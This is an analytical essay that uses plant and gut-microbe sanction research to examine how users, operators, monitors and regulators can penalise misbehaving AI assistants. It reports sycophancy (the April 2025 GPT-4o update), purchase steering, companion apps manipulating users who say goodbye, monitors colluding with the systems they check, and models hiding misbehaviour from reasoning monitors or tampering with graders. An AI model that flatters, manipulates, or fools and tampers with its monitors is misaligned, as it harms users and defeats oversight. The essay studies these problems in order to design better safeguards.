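A cheat in nature would be a mutant rather than a normal strain deprived of nitrogen, and some tests with mutants have had different results. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* reports a test on soybeans that carried both a normal strain and a mutant that could not fix nitrogen. The researchers found no evidence that the plants penalized the mutant, judging by how many bacteria in the nodules were still viable.

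In *A mechanistic molecular test of the plant-sanction hypothesis in legume-rhizobia mutualism*, Marco, Perez-Arnedo and colleagues divided the roots of two soybean varieties so that each half carried a different strain of bacteria, one of them a mutant. After three and five weeks, the mutant's nodules did not contain significantly fewer viable bacteria than the other strain's. A gene that becomes active in dying nodules was also no more active in the mutant's nodules.

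The test was small, with six to ten nodules per treatment on each date, and the team picked well-developed nodules of similar size. If a plant penalises bad partners by keeping their nodules small, this choice would hide part of the effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because Kiers's team had also found fewer non-working bacteria per gram of nodule. Marco and colleagues also point out that a cheat does less damage when other partners are working. Their plants with only the mutant died of nitrogen shortage after about six weeks, but a plant with working bacteria on half its roots still had a supply of nitrogen.

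### When peas tolerate a poor partner

Pea nodules contain two kinds of bacterial cell. Some swell up and fix nitrogen but can never live freely again. Others stay small, fix nothing and can return to the soil when the nodule dies. A penalty affects a strain's future only if it harms these small reproductive cells.

Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, gave peas pairs of rhizobia strains drawn from three that differed only in how much nitrogen they fixed. The first fixed a normal amount, the second about 30% as much and the third none. The plants penalised the 30% strain only when the normal one was also present. The 30% strain's nodules then held fewer nitrogen-fixing cells, and its reproductive cells were smaller, which is a sign of starvation. When it was paired with the strain that fixed none, the peas treated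 it as a good partner.

After 28 days, however, the penalised nodules still held as many reproductive cells as the others. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, the number of viable bacteria had collapsed by day 56, so the loss that matters most for the strain's future may come late. Underwood and colleagues did not track the surviving bacteria after they entered the soil. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a 2007 conference abstract, notes that slow escape from the nodule and predators in the soil can reduce the number of bacteria far below what nodule counts suggest.

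The penalty also weakens if poor partners are common. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, mixed the normal strain and the weaker one in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The more of a plant's nodules the weaker strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, until they were nearly as big as the normal ones. A plant that relies on mediocre bacteria for most of its nitrogen would lose that supply if it starved them.

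The same researchers grew peas with their roots divided between two pots. The weaker strain's nodules stayed small even when the better strain was in the other pot, so the plant compares nodules across its whole root system. It can also detect fairly small differences, since peas penalised a strain that fixed 67% of the normal amount when the normal strain was present. They also penalised the weaker strain, which fixed 43% in this experiment, when it competed with the 67% strain. All these results are for nodule size, which reflects how much carbon the plant supplies, and Underwood and Poole did not count the bacteria.

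### Cheats that share a nodule

Two strains can also occupy one nodule. *Mixed Nodule Infection in Sinorhizobium meliloti–Medicago sativa Symbiosis* reports alfalfa experiments in which 27% to 100% of nodules were mixed, and in some of these a poor partner did well alongside a good one.

Underwood and colleagues examined pea nodules that contained both the normal strain and the one that fixed nothing. The two strains had similar numbers of nitrogen-fixing cells and reproductive cells of similar size. When a nodule began to break down, the plant cells burst regardless of which strain they held. The peas evidently responded to the nodule's total output, penalising mixed nodules less than those with only the non-fixing strain. The normal strain was therefore penalised because the other strain fixed no nitrogen. The non-fixing strain even had more reproductive cells than the normal one, although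 overall, sharing a nodule did not protect it from the penalty.

Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Friends and Foes*, found that peas could favour one strain within a nodule. On plants without aphids, the fixing strain occupied 39% more area than the non-fixing one. On plants exposed to aphids for three days, this difference disappeared, though the penalty on separate nodules continued. The non-fixing strain was a mutant that could not take in the plant's main supply of carbon, so it may have grown less for that reason, but this would not explain the effect of the aphids. Area is also a rough guide to the number of bacteria. If peas can penalise a single strain inside a nodule, they don't always do so.

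### What a penalty needs

These experiments suggest four requirements for an effective penalty:

- The host detects poor performance.
- It can attribute the poor performance to a particular partner and penalise that partner separately.
- It has an alternative, so that it can afford to give the poor partner less.
- The loss falls on whatever gets copied.

A user can withhold payment, permissions, data or renewal, and each meets these requirements to a different extent.

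| What the user withholds | Can she single out one function? | Does she need an alternative? | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a task | Yes, if the operator charges by the task | Only for that task | The fee |
| Permissions | Yes, if the settings are detailed enough | Only for that function, which she may be able to do herself | Commissions or usage fees; under a flat fee, nothing |
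| Data | Partly, by deleting memories or refusing to let the operator train on them | No, but the assistant may serve her less well | A very small part of its training data |
| Renewal | No | Yes, unless she can manage without an assistant | All her future subscription payments |

None of these penalties helps if the user doesn't notice the problem, and most participants in the e-book experiment didn't notice the steering. A record of actions, such as the one Muse keeps, shows what the assistant bought. To judge whether it should have bought something else, the user also needs to see which other products it considered, what they cost and whether anyone paid for the recommendation.

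She also has to work out what went wrong. An unwanted $30 purchase could come from the model's own tendencies, the operator's instructions, a misleading shop page or her own vague request. Revoking the assistant's access to the shop would stop further purchases in all four cases, but it would penalise the operator for a mistake that may have been the shop's. If the analogy with Wendlandt's aphids holds, a user who is ill or overworked may still drop an assistant that obviously fails, but she is unlikely to check its purchases one by one. That is when she would most need safeguards that work without her attention.

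Revoking a permission is the most precise penalty, but under a flat fee it may save the operator money on computing. It penalizes the operator only if the operator earns something from the function that the permission allowed.

A penalty may impose a real loss without affecting the weights and product design, which are what get copied. Scolding the assistant or deleting its persona, for example, changes only one user's copy. Cancelling reduces the operator's income, but perhaps too late to affect its choice of the next version. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* assumes that a cycle of training and deployment takes between three months and a year. If an operator compares two versions after a month, it won't count a user who decides during that month to leave when their annual plan ends. An assessor should therefore ask which losses the operator counts and when it counts them.

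### Why cancelling is like penalising a mixed nodule

Suppose an assistant's help with paperwork is worth $60 a month to a user, its shopping advice costs her $15 a month in bad purchases, and the subscription is $20 a month. Cancelling would stop the bad purchases but leave her $25 a month worse off overall, so the operator has little reason to fear that she will cancel, even after she notices the problem.

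| The user's choice | Her monthly gain |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | $60 − $15 − $20 = $25 |
| Cancel | $0 |
| Turn off shopping only | $60 − $20 = $40 |
| Move to an equally good assistant that doesn't steer her | $60 − $20 = $40 |

If she values the effort of moving at $90, she recovers it in six months. But if the other assistant also steers her into bad purchases, at $12 a month, she gains only $3 a month by moving and needs two and a half years to recover the $90. She is then like a pea plant with mediocre bacteria in most of its nodules. Most of her power to penalise an assistant comes from having a better one available.

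If she does cancel, the penalty falls on both the paperwork function and the shopping function, as it does on both strains in a mixed nodule. The operator learns that a customer has left but not which function made her leave. The shopping function may even gain within the company. If it earns commissions and the paperwork function earns only the subscription, an operator that has to save money may cut the paperwork function. Similarly, the non-fixing bacteria in Underwood's mixed nodules outnumbered the fixing ones, although the plant was penalising the nodule they shared.

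An operator can avoid this by charging for each function separately or by reducing the fee when a user turns one off. Asking people why they are leaving would also help, provided the answers reach whoever chooses the next version.

### How large the expected loss must be

A penalty that users or monitors impose only some of the time can still work if it is large enough. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how large it must be for a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. His definition of a sanction covers losses that monitors impose, retirement by the developer and customers leaving.

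Give each variant one unit of resources. An aligned variant leaves a share x to humans and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned variant leaves nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − σq. It spreads if it keeps more than the aligned variant, which means

1 − σq > 1 − x, or σq < x

The probability of detection multiplied by the penalty must therefore be at least the share, x, that an aligned variant gives up. For an assistant, x could be the share of its possible income that an honest version gives up by refusing commissions. Suppose x is 10% and a version caught steering users loses 40% of its income.

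| | Detection 20% | Detection 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| The misaligned version keeps | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| The aligned version keeps | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Result | The misaligned version spreads | The misaligned version dies out |

A penalty slightly too small to stop misaligned versions from taking over still delays them. Suppose they start as 1% of the population, and each version multiplies in every round by the amount it keeps. With no penalty, misaligned versions become the majority after about 44 rounds. With an expected penalty of 0.08, this takes more than 200 rounds.

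By the same formula, more generous assistants need more protection. If the honest version gave up half its possible income, a 40% penalty would be too small even if monitors caught every offender. But a developer that withdraws a harmful version completely, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, removes everything that version would have earned. With complete withdrawal and x at 0.10, a 10% chance of detection would be enough.

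Mohseni's formula does not include false alarms. If monitors also penalise honest versions with probability f, an honest version keeps 1 − x − σf, and the penalty works only if σ(q − f) ≥ x. With detection at q = 30%, false alarms at f = 10% and a penalty of σ = 40%, σ(q − f) is 0.08, which is too low to stop the misaligned version from spreading. Users who leave an assistant because of an unfounded rumour therefore weaken the penalty on assistants that deserve it.

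The result depends on the assumption that variants with more resources spread faster. Developers can select for other things, and Mohseni counts their choices as a form of sanction. The assumption seems reasonable for a commercial assistant unless its operator has committed to another standard.

### When the monitors are AI systems

Few people have time to read everything an assistant does, so operators use other AI systems to check it. Mohseni considers what happens if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they check. Let z be the share of that population that is misaligned, and suppose that misaligned monitors report nothing. If detection would be q₀ with only honest monitors, it falls to q₀(1 − z). The two kinds of variant then do equally well when z equals

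z† = 1 − x / (σq₀)

This is a tipping point. Misaligned variants die out below it, but above it each new one weakens the monitoring further, and they take over. With the values that worked before (x = 0.10, σ = 0.4 and q₀ = 0.3), the tipping point is 1 − 0.10/0.12, or about 17%.

At 10% misaligned, detection is 27% and the expected penalty is 0.108, which is still enough, but at 20% misaligned, detection falls to 24% and the penalty to 0.096, which is too low. The same monitoring can therefore work for years and then fail after a moderate change in the population. Doubling q₀ to 0.6 would raise the tipping point to about 58%, so with better detection the penalty would stay high enough at a much larger misaligned share.

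A personal assistant could pass the tipping point in one step if it and its monitor run on the same weights, because an update that gives one of them a harmful tendency probably gives it to the other. Muse's Sentinel is a separate agent, but an assessor would also need to know whether it uses the same model as Muse and whether Meta updates both together. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they check. A model from another developer would be further outside than a copy of the assistant's model, although the two may share training data and weaknesses. People are further outside still, as are simple programs that compare a bank statement with a list of approved purchases.

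Detection may also get harder as AI becomes more capable. In Mohseni's simulation, where AI capability rises steadily, humans stayed better off for longer if evaluation quality did not fall. If selection among variants was fast, humans took less time to become worse off than they had been before AI.

### Why too few users will check

Users can also reward good assistants, by renewing or by giving them more to do. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao show that such rewards favour good behaviour only if they reach the right systems often enough. An aligned AI in their model gives up a fraction c of its resources to serve people. People reward an aligned AI with probability s and a self-directed one, which serves only its own growth, with probability 1 − s. The reward is a fraction B of what a self-directed AI normally earns. Alignment then brings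 an average advantage of (2s − 1)B, and selection favours full alignment if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Suppose alignment uses 10% of an AI's resources and the reward is worth 25%. If people reward an aligned AI 60% of the time and a self-directed one 40% of the time, the aligned AI's average advantage is 5%, which is too small to make up for the 10%. At 70% and 30%, the advantage is 10%, which is just enough. If people reward both equally often, as a user does by renewing every subscription without checking, no reward is large enough.

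Some alignment can survive without these ordinary rewards, because people also choose which systems to restore after a failure hits every copy at once. But if such failures happen in 2% of cycles and alignment puts a system at a 10% disadvantage, selection favours aligned behaviour at most 20% of the time.

Careful targeting takes effort, and many of its benefits go to people who made none. This makes it similar to what economists call a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Suppose a million people use an assistant whose steering costs each of them $5 a month. One user could spend an hour, which she values at $20, documenting the problem, and this would raise the chance that the operator fixes it by 1 in 100,000. For each month the fix would last, that increase is worth $50 to all users together but only a small fraction of a cent to her, so she has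 no financial reason to spend the hour.

Lo and Zhao find that when everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours people who avoid the burden of targeting. Targeting can survive if the people who do it also gain something privately, but only if enough of them take part to affect how AI behaves. When some stop, AI becomes less aligned, and the others have less reason to continue. In their model this happens through natural selection among humans, which would take generations, but users can give up a tedious task within a week for the same reason.

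Legumes seem to avoid this problem. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues developed a model in which an individual plant benefits from penalising poor partners. A plant that moves resources to its better nodules gets more nitrogen, whatever its neighbours do. Some of a user's penalties also benefit her directly. Revoking an assistant's access to a shop stops her own losses that day, whereas investigating a suspicion, writing a complaint or cancelling in protest mostly helps other people. A designer who wants users to penalise bad service should therefore make the penalties that benefit the user quick and easy.

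Such private choices can add up. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit, an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes an experiment with five lines of barrel medick, a relative of alfalfa. The more beneficial starting strains of bacteria quickly became more common with all five lines, even though some were less selective than others. Plants may therefore improve the bacteria in their local soil without coordinating. Users' choices can improve an assistant in this way only if the operator counts them when selecting the next version.

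### Audits, user unions and regulators

An audit spreads the cost of detection across an assistant's users. If it costs $500,000 and the assistant has a million users, each user's share is 50 cents, far less than an hour of her time is worth. An auditor can also find steering that no single user could. Suppose an honest assistant would pick a certain seller's product 20% of the time and steering raises this to 25%. Over ten purchases, a user would expect the honest assistant to pick that seller twice and the steered one to pick it two or three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who sends the steered assistant 2,000 requests with a commission at stake and 2,000 without one would expect it to pick that seller 500 times in the first set and 400 in the second, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

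An auditor can also use the test to trace the problem to the shopping function, because only the commission differs between the two sets of requests. But the result applies only to the version tested, which the operator can replace the next day. An operator that pays for the audit also has some influence over it, because it can hire a different auditor next time. Publishing the results penalizes the operator only if users, business customers or regulators act on them.

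A user union could use the findings to make the operator lose money. Its members would agree to act together, for example by revoking the assistant's access to shops until the operator stopped taking commissions. If 100,000 members each generated $20 a month in commissions, the operator would lose $2 million a month and would know exactly which function had caused the loss. Members would keep the help with paperwork that they value. A mass cancellation would end that help too, which is the problem of the mixed nodule.

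Getting people to join would be difficult, because users who stay out would benefit from a successful campaign without giving up anything. A union could offer benefits only to members, such as detailed test results or help with moving their memories to another assistant. It could also ask for conditional pledges, so that nobody has to act until, say, 50,000 others have promised to do the same. That would address the threshold in Lo and Zhao's model, because no one would take part in a campaign too small to have an effect. The union would still need an alternative it could threaten to switch to, unless its members could manage without the function for a while.

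Regulators can act even when users have no alternative, and they can impose larger losses than any boycott could. Mohseni's condition shows why this matters when steering is hard to detect. If an honest version gives up 10% of its possible income and monitors catch only 5% of offenders, the penalty would have to be more than twice everything the offending version earns. Customers can take away at most all of that income, but a regulator can also fine the operator on what it earns elsewhere. It can also order the operator to withdraw the offending version, so that the penalty falls directly on the version that would otherwise be copied.

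Lo and Zhao find that if evaluation is imperfect, severe penalties can make it more profitable to appear compliant or evade control than to comply. A regulator with weak tests may therefore gain more from improving them than from raising its fines. It also has to maintain its restrictions after they succeed, because in Lo and Zhao's model, alignment that depends on restrictions gradually erodes once they end, unless people's ordinary rewards continue to favour it.

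## Choosing what to monitor so that it cannot be faked

A penalty works only if someone notices that an assistant has done badly, but users and operators can rarely observe directly whether it is helping the user. They see signs that usually accompany help, such as a high rating or a renewed subscription, and an assistant may keep producing those signs after it has stopped helping. Animals have a similar problem with their gut bacteria, because an immune system can detect a particular molecule on a bacterium but not the bacterium's overall effect on health.

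### How a helpful strain loses

Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, modelled a host and the competing strains of one bacterial species inside it. The host uses a share *a* of its resources to feed the bacteria, and each strain uses a share *b* of its own to help the host, for example by making a vitamin or staying out of the host's tissues. The host can also control the bacteria, for example with an immune system, but this takes resources and kills some of the helpful bacteria.

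What a strain gets back for helping depends on relatedness, R, which measures how far one bacterium's genes predict those of the others in the same host. If the host has a single strain, R is 1. If it has ten equally common strains, R is 0.1. Without control, and with one bacterial generation per host generation, a strain's fitness in the model is

W = (1 − b) + x · y · a · [R · b + (1 − R) · b̄]

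where x is the benefit to the host from each unit of bacterial help, y is the benefit to the bacteria from each unit of the host's help, and b̄ is the average help that the strains provide. Only the term R · b depends on what this strain does. The term with b̄ goes to every strain, whether it helps or not.

Sharp and Foster usually set x and y to 2. Suppose also that the host gives half its resources (a = 0.5) and that one strain invests 0.2 in helping.

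| | One strain (R = 1) | Ten strains (R = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of helping | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Return from its own help | 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Net gain | 0.20 | −0.16 |

With these values, helping is worthwhile only if R is above 0.5. Kiers's group had raised the same problem about plants that host many strains at once.

Bacteria also divide many times during a host's life. In that time the strains compete on growth rate alone, and a strain that uses resources to help the host grows more slowly. Starting with a single strain doesn't protect the host for long, because mutation and new arrivals introduce rivals. Suppose helping slows a strain's growth by 2% per generation, and a rival that doesn't help starts as one cell in a thousand. The rival outnumbers the helpful strain after about 340 generations. If the bacteria divide four times a day, this takes less than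 three months, compared with about 30 years for a human generation.

In the model, cooperation collapsed across a wide range of conditions when there were many bacterial generations per host generation. Changing how help translated into benefit did not change this. Estimates of relatedness in the human gut are fairly high, but people live so much longer than bacteria that the model still predicts a collapse if only mutual benefit holds the partnership together.

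### How control rescues cooperation, and how it fails

A host can reverse this by making helpful strains grow faster. Suppose the way it feeds the helpful strain adds 5% to that strain's growth each generation, more than offsetting the 2% it loses by helping. After 100 generations, the helpful strain's numbers relative to its rival will have risen about 17-fold. Without the host's control, they would have fallen to about 13% of their starting level. Control becomes more powerful over many generations because the host's preference acts in each one, while cooperation declines over the same period if nobody selects for it.

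Sharp and Foster found that hosts evolved control at every level of relatedness among their bacteria when the bacteria went through many generations per host generation. When the bacteria went through few, hosts evolved control only if relatedness was fairly low, since a host with one strain has no other strain to choose.

Control could also undermine itself. In simulations where no new microbes arrived from outside, every strain became helpful, so hosts gained nothing from the effort of controlling them. Hosts then lost that control, and cooperation broke down. An operator may be similarly tempted to drop a test that has caught nothing for two years.

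Sharp and Foster then allowed bacteria to fake the sign that the host monitors. They wrote the relation between the monitored trait, B, and the help, b, as

b = γ · B

When γ is 1, the help matches the trait, and when γ is 0, the two are unrelated. Suppose two strains both show the trait at a level of 0.8. The first has a γ of 1 and gives 0.8 of its resources to the host, while the second has a γ of 0.25 and gives only 0.2. The host can't tell them apart, so it favours them equally, and the second strain grows faster because it gives away less.

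When γ, the link between the trait and helping, could evolve, the bacteria kept the trait and stopped helping. Control no longer benefited hosts, and both control and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation returned when the researchers restored the link. Control therefore depends on finding a trait that bacteria can't easily keep if they stop helping.

### Evidence from bacterial genomes

Sharp and Foster looked for the effects of control in two bacterial traits. The first was the flagellum, a whip-like tail that bacteria use to swim. Flagella can help bacteria break through the lining of the gut, and vertebrates have a receptor, TLR5, that detects the protein flagella are made of and triggers an immune response. If such responses have shaped bacterial evolution, bacteria that live in animals should lose their flagella more often than those that live elsewhere.

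The researchers reconstructed how often flagella had disappeared on a family tree of 3,833 bacterial strains, 1,262 of them from hosts. They compared explanations using a log Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data support one model over another. A value above 2 is significant evidence, and one above 10 is very strong. The value for a link between flagella and living in a host was 47. The value for bacteria losing flagella faster in hosts was above 2 in this collection and 15 in a second one, which had 13,757 groups of bacteria. Bacteria in vertebrates also lost flagella faster than those in invertebrates, with a value of 6.

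The second trait was the production of butyrate, a fatty acid that feeds colon cells and that the immune system also monitors. Bacteria in hosts were predicted to keep this trait, and bacteria in vertebrates did lose the relevant genes more slowly than other bacteria, with a value of 36.

These are correlations across species, and something else about life inside an animal might explain them. That is less likely for flagella, because experiments show that swimming helps bacteria persist in the gut, so we would expect bacteria to keep the ability if hosts did not control them. The comparison between vertebrates and invertebrates is weaker evidence, because vertebrates tend to live longer as well as having TLR5. The tests also did not measure how much healthier the hosts became. They support the idea that hosts have shaped two bacterial traits, but they don't show that control sustains the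 whole partnership.

The most useful finding for a designer is that TLR5 detects a part of the flagellum that also holds the flagellum together, so most changes to that part stop the bacterium from swimming normally. Sharp and Foster checked the four positions that matter most for detection in 1,535 strains from 11 species that TLR5 should recognise, and found one change in one strain. *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, swims without alerting TLR5, but it needed several further mutations to keep its flagellum working. Some other bacteria coat their flagella or stop making them inside the host. Bacteria can therefore evade TLR5, but doing so usually puts them at some disadvantage.

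### Fast updates and shared attention

A personal assistant also goes through many generations during its relationship with one user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. Each could combine many smaller changes that OpenAI had tested separately. If an assistant's advice helped a user pay off a debt in a year, the operator would have chosen about five new versions before it could see that result, based on what it could measure within weeks.

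The counterpart of relatedness is the share of a user's gain that returns to whatever produced it. Suppose a product has ten features, and the operator keeps the ones that people use most. The calendar feature saves a user an hour, which she spends equally on all ten, so the calendar gets back six minutes. But a feature that sends her alarming notifications keeps all the time it takes from her. The same happens if the ten features are separate apps from different companies, all competing for her attention.

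She might benefit at once from having fewer competing features. *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* (Patel and West, 2022) models bacteria that make toxins to kill competing strains. Some bacteria make more toxin when they detect unrelated strains, so a host with many strains gets less help because they put so much energy into fighting. Biologists had wondered why a host would use resources to keep its symbionts closely related, since any increase in their helpfulness would take generations to evolve. In the model, the host gains immediately because its symbionts fight less. A user who silences nine of the ten features likewise has fewer interruptions that day, even if the tenth never improves.

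The comparison is weakest on who does the monitoring. An immune system belongs to the host, so a host with a bad one leaves fewer offspring. An assistant's operator runs most of the tests, and it can prosper even when those tests favour harmful versions. But the operator can quickly change what it measures, whereas a new immune receptor takes many generations to evolve.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

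OpenAI tests updates on a small group of users before releasing them. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product. In April 2025, these signals led OpenAI to release a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The model also encouraged users' anger, confirmed their doubts, and urged them to act on impulse.

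The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The users who tried the new version liked it, and it did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response.

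OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good.

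In Sharp and Foster's terms, approval was the monitored trait, and γ fell. Training made the model more likely to produce whatever earned approval, and agreement sometimes earned more approval than good advice. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to evade a test. Ratings can still help an operator find faults because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are less reliable as a training target, because a model can learn to please people without correcting the faults.

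### Why people rate flattery highly

Experiments suggest that this wasn't limited to one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

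The team then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for half of them. Compared with the others, this half rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a second experiment, with 804 people who read about an invented conflict, the effects on judgement were larger and the difference in rated quality was about the same.

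The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about their point of view, which may be part of the reason. The effects hardly changed when the team controlled for participants' personalities and attitudes to AI, so an operator can't assume that only a few gullible users are at risk. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the paper in *Science* under the same title. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

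The researchers asked participants what they intended to do but didn't check whether they did it. Apologising is also not always the right response to a quarrel. But even if only some of the lost apologies would have done any good, the result is a problem for an operator choosing between the two versions, because the one that left people with a more one-sided view of their quarrel got better ratings and would probably have got more return visits too.

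### When the user doesn't know that she has been misled

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, found a similar pattern. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her moral judgements with the assistant's, or leading her to act against her own values. In one common pattern, a user asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent the assistant's text word for word and came back for the next message.

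The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations could therefore barely change while an assistant's advice on relationships got much worse.

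The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In some cases, the risk seemed to have become real. Where users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgements, often with signs of regret, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote, then said it didn't sound like them. Where users had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average.

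Ratings thus seem to reflect harm only when the user has noticed it. Other explanations are possible. People choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier was also imperfect, though it came within one step of human judges on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time.

Replacing users' ratings with a model's may not solve the problem. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two answers people would prefer and to supply the reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

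### Session length, retention and the long goodbye

Time spent is an even worse guide for an assistant that does errands, because one that books a flight in a minute has a shorter session than one that takes ten. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, have a stronger reason to lengthen conversations, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases.

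De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, they had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss.

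| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one that sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that the source of income matters, but one app is weak evidence. The audit also can't show whether the other companies designed these replies, selected for them without realising it, or never checked.

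The replies keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 participants, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. After the neutral farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When the companion said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, those averages rose to 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave.

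Tracking retention would catch some of these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a single farewell from an invented app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the companion begged the user to stay and 74 when it pretended to hold her by the arm. After the hint about one more thing, the average was 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral farewell, although people recognised the hint as more manipulative. An operator that watched both session length and cancellations would therefore drop the clumsy tactics and keep the hint, which was the most effective one. However, these were stated intentions after a single message, and people might tire of the hint after a month.

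### Why a heavier penalty doesn't repair a weak signal

A heavier penalty may not make up for a signal that is easy to fake. Lo and Zhao found in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that it can favour versions that only appear to comply. Evaluators sometimes penalise a version that really does comply, while a version that has put effort into a convincing appearance avoids the penalty altogether. As the penalty rises, those mistakes hurt compliant versions more, until faking compliance becomes the better strategy. Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. The harder the signal is to fake, the larger the penalty can be before faking becomes the better strategy.

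An AI system may also fool or tamper with the monitor itself, which a bacterium can do only through blind mutation. Lo and Zhao cite experiments in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in the models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 test at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

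### Signals that are harder to fake

TLR5 works well because it detects a part that the bacterium needs to swim. An operator can likewise measure something that an assistant can produce only by helping. Suppose two versions of an assistant each handle 100 refund claims. The first obtains 60 refunds and reports 60, while the second obtains 30 and reports 90. An operator that counts reported refunds will keep the second version, but one that counts payments on users' bank statements will keep the first. The second version could raise its count of payments only by obtaining more refunds.

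| Signal | How an assistant could raise it without helping | Does it fall when the user is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Agree with her, or report work it hasn't done | Only if she notices before she rates |
| Session length | Take longer, or give her reasons to stay | No, and it may rise |
| Retention | Create habits, or make leaving difficult | Only if she notices and can leave |
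| Later judgement | Persuade her that a bad result was good, or someone else's fault | Often, unless she still believes something false |
| Delayed outcome | Improve the measured outcome at the expense of others | Yes, if the outcome includes that harm, but late |
| Independent record | The same, or tamper with the record | Yes, for whatever the record covers |

Delayed outcomes, such as a user's savings after six months, are difficult to fake, but if an operator updates its assistant every ten weeks, a six-month result comes two or three versions too late. The operator can still use these results to test faster signals. For example, it could compare 1,000 users' first-week ratings with their finances six months later. If the ratings don't predict the finances, the operator should stop using them to choose versions, at least for financial advice. It would have to repeat the comparison after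 major updates, because selecting for high ratings can weaken the link between ratings and finances. Savings may also rise for other reasons, such as a new job, so the operator would need a comparison group, as in the trials that a later section describes.

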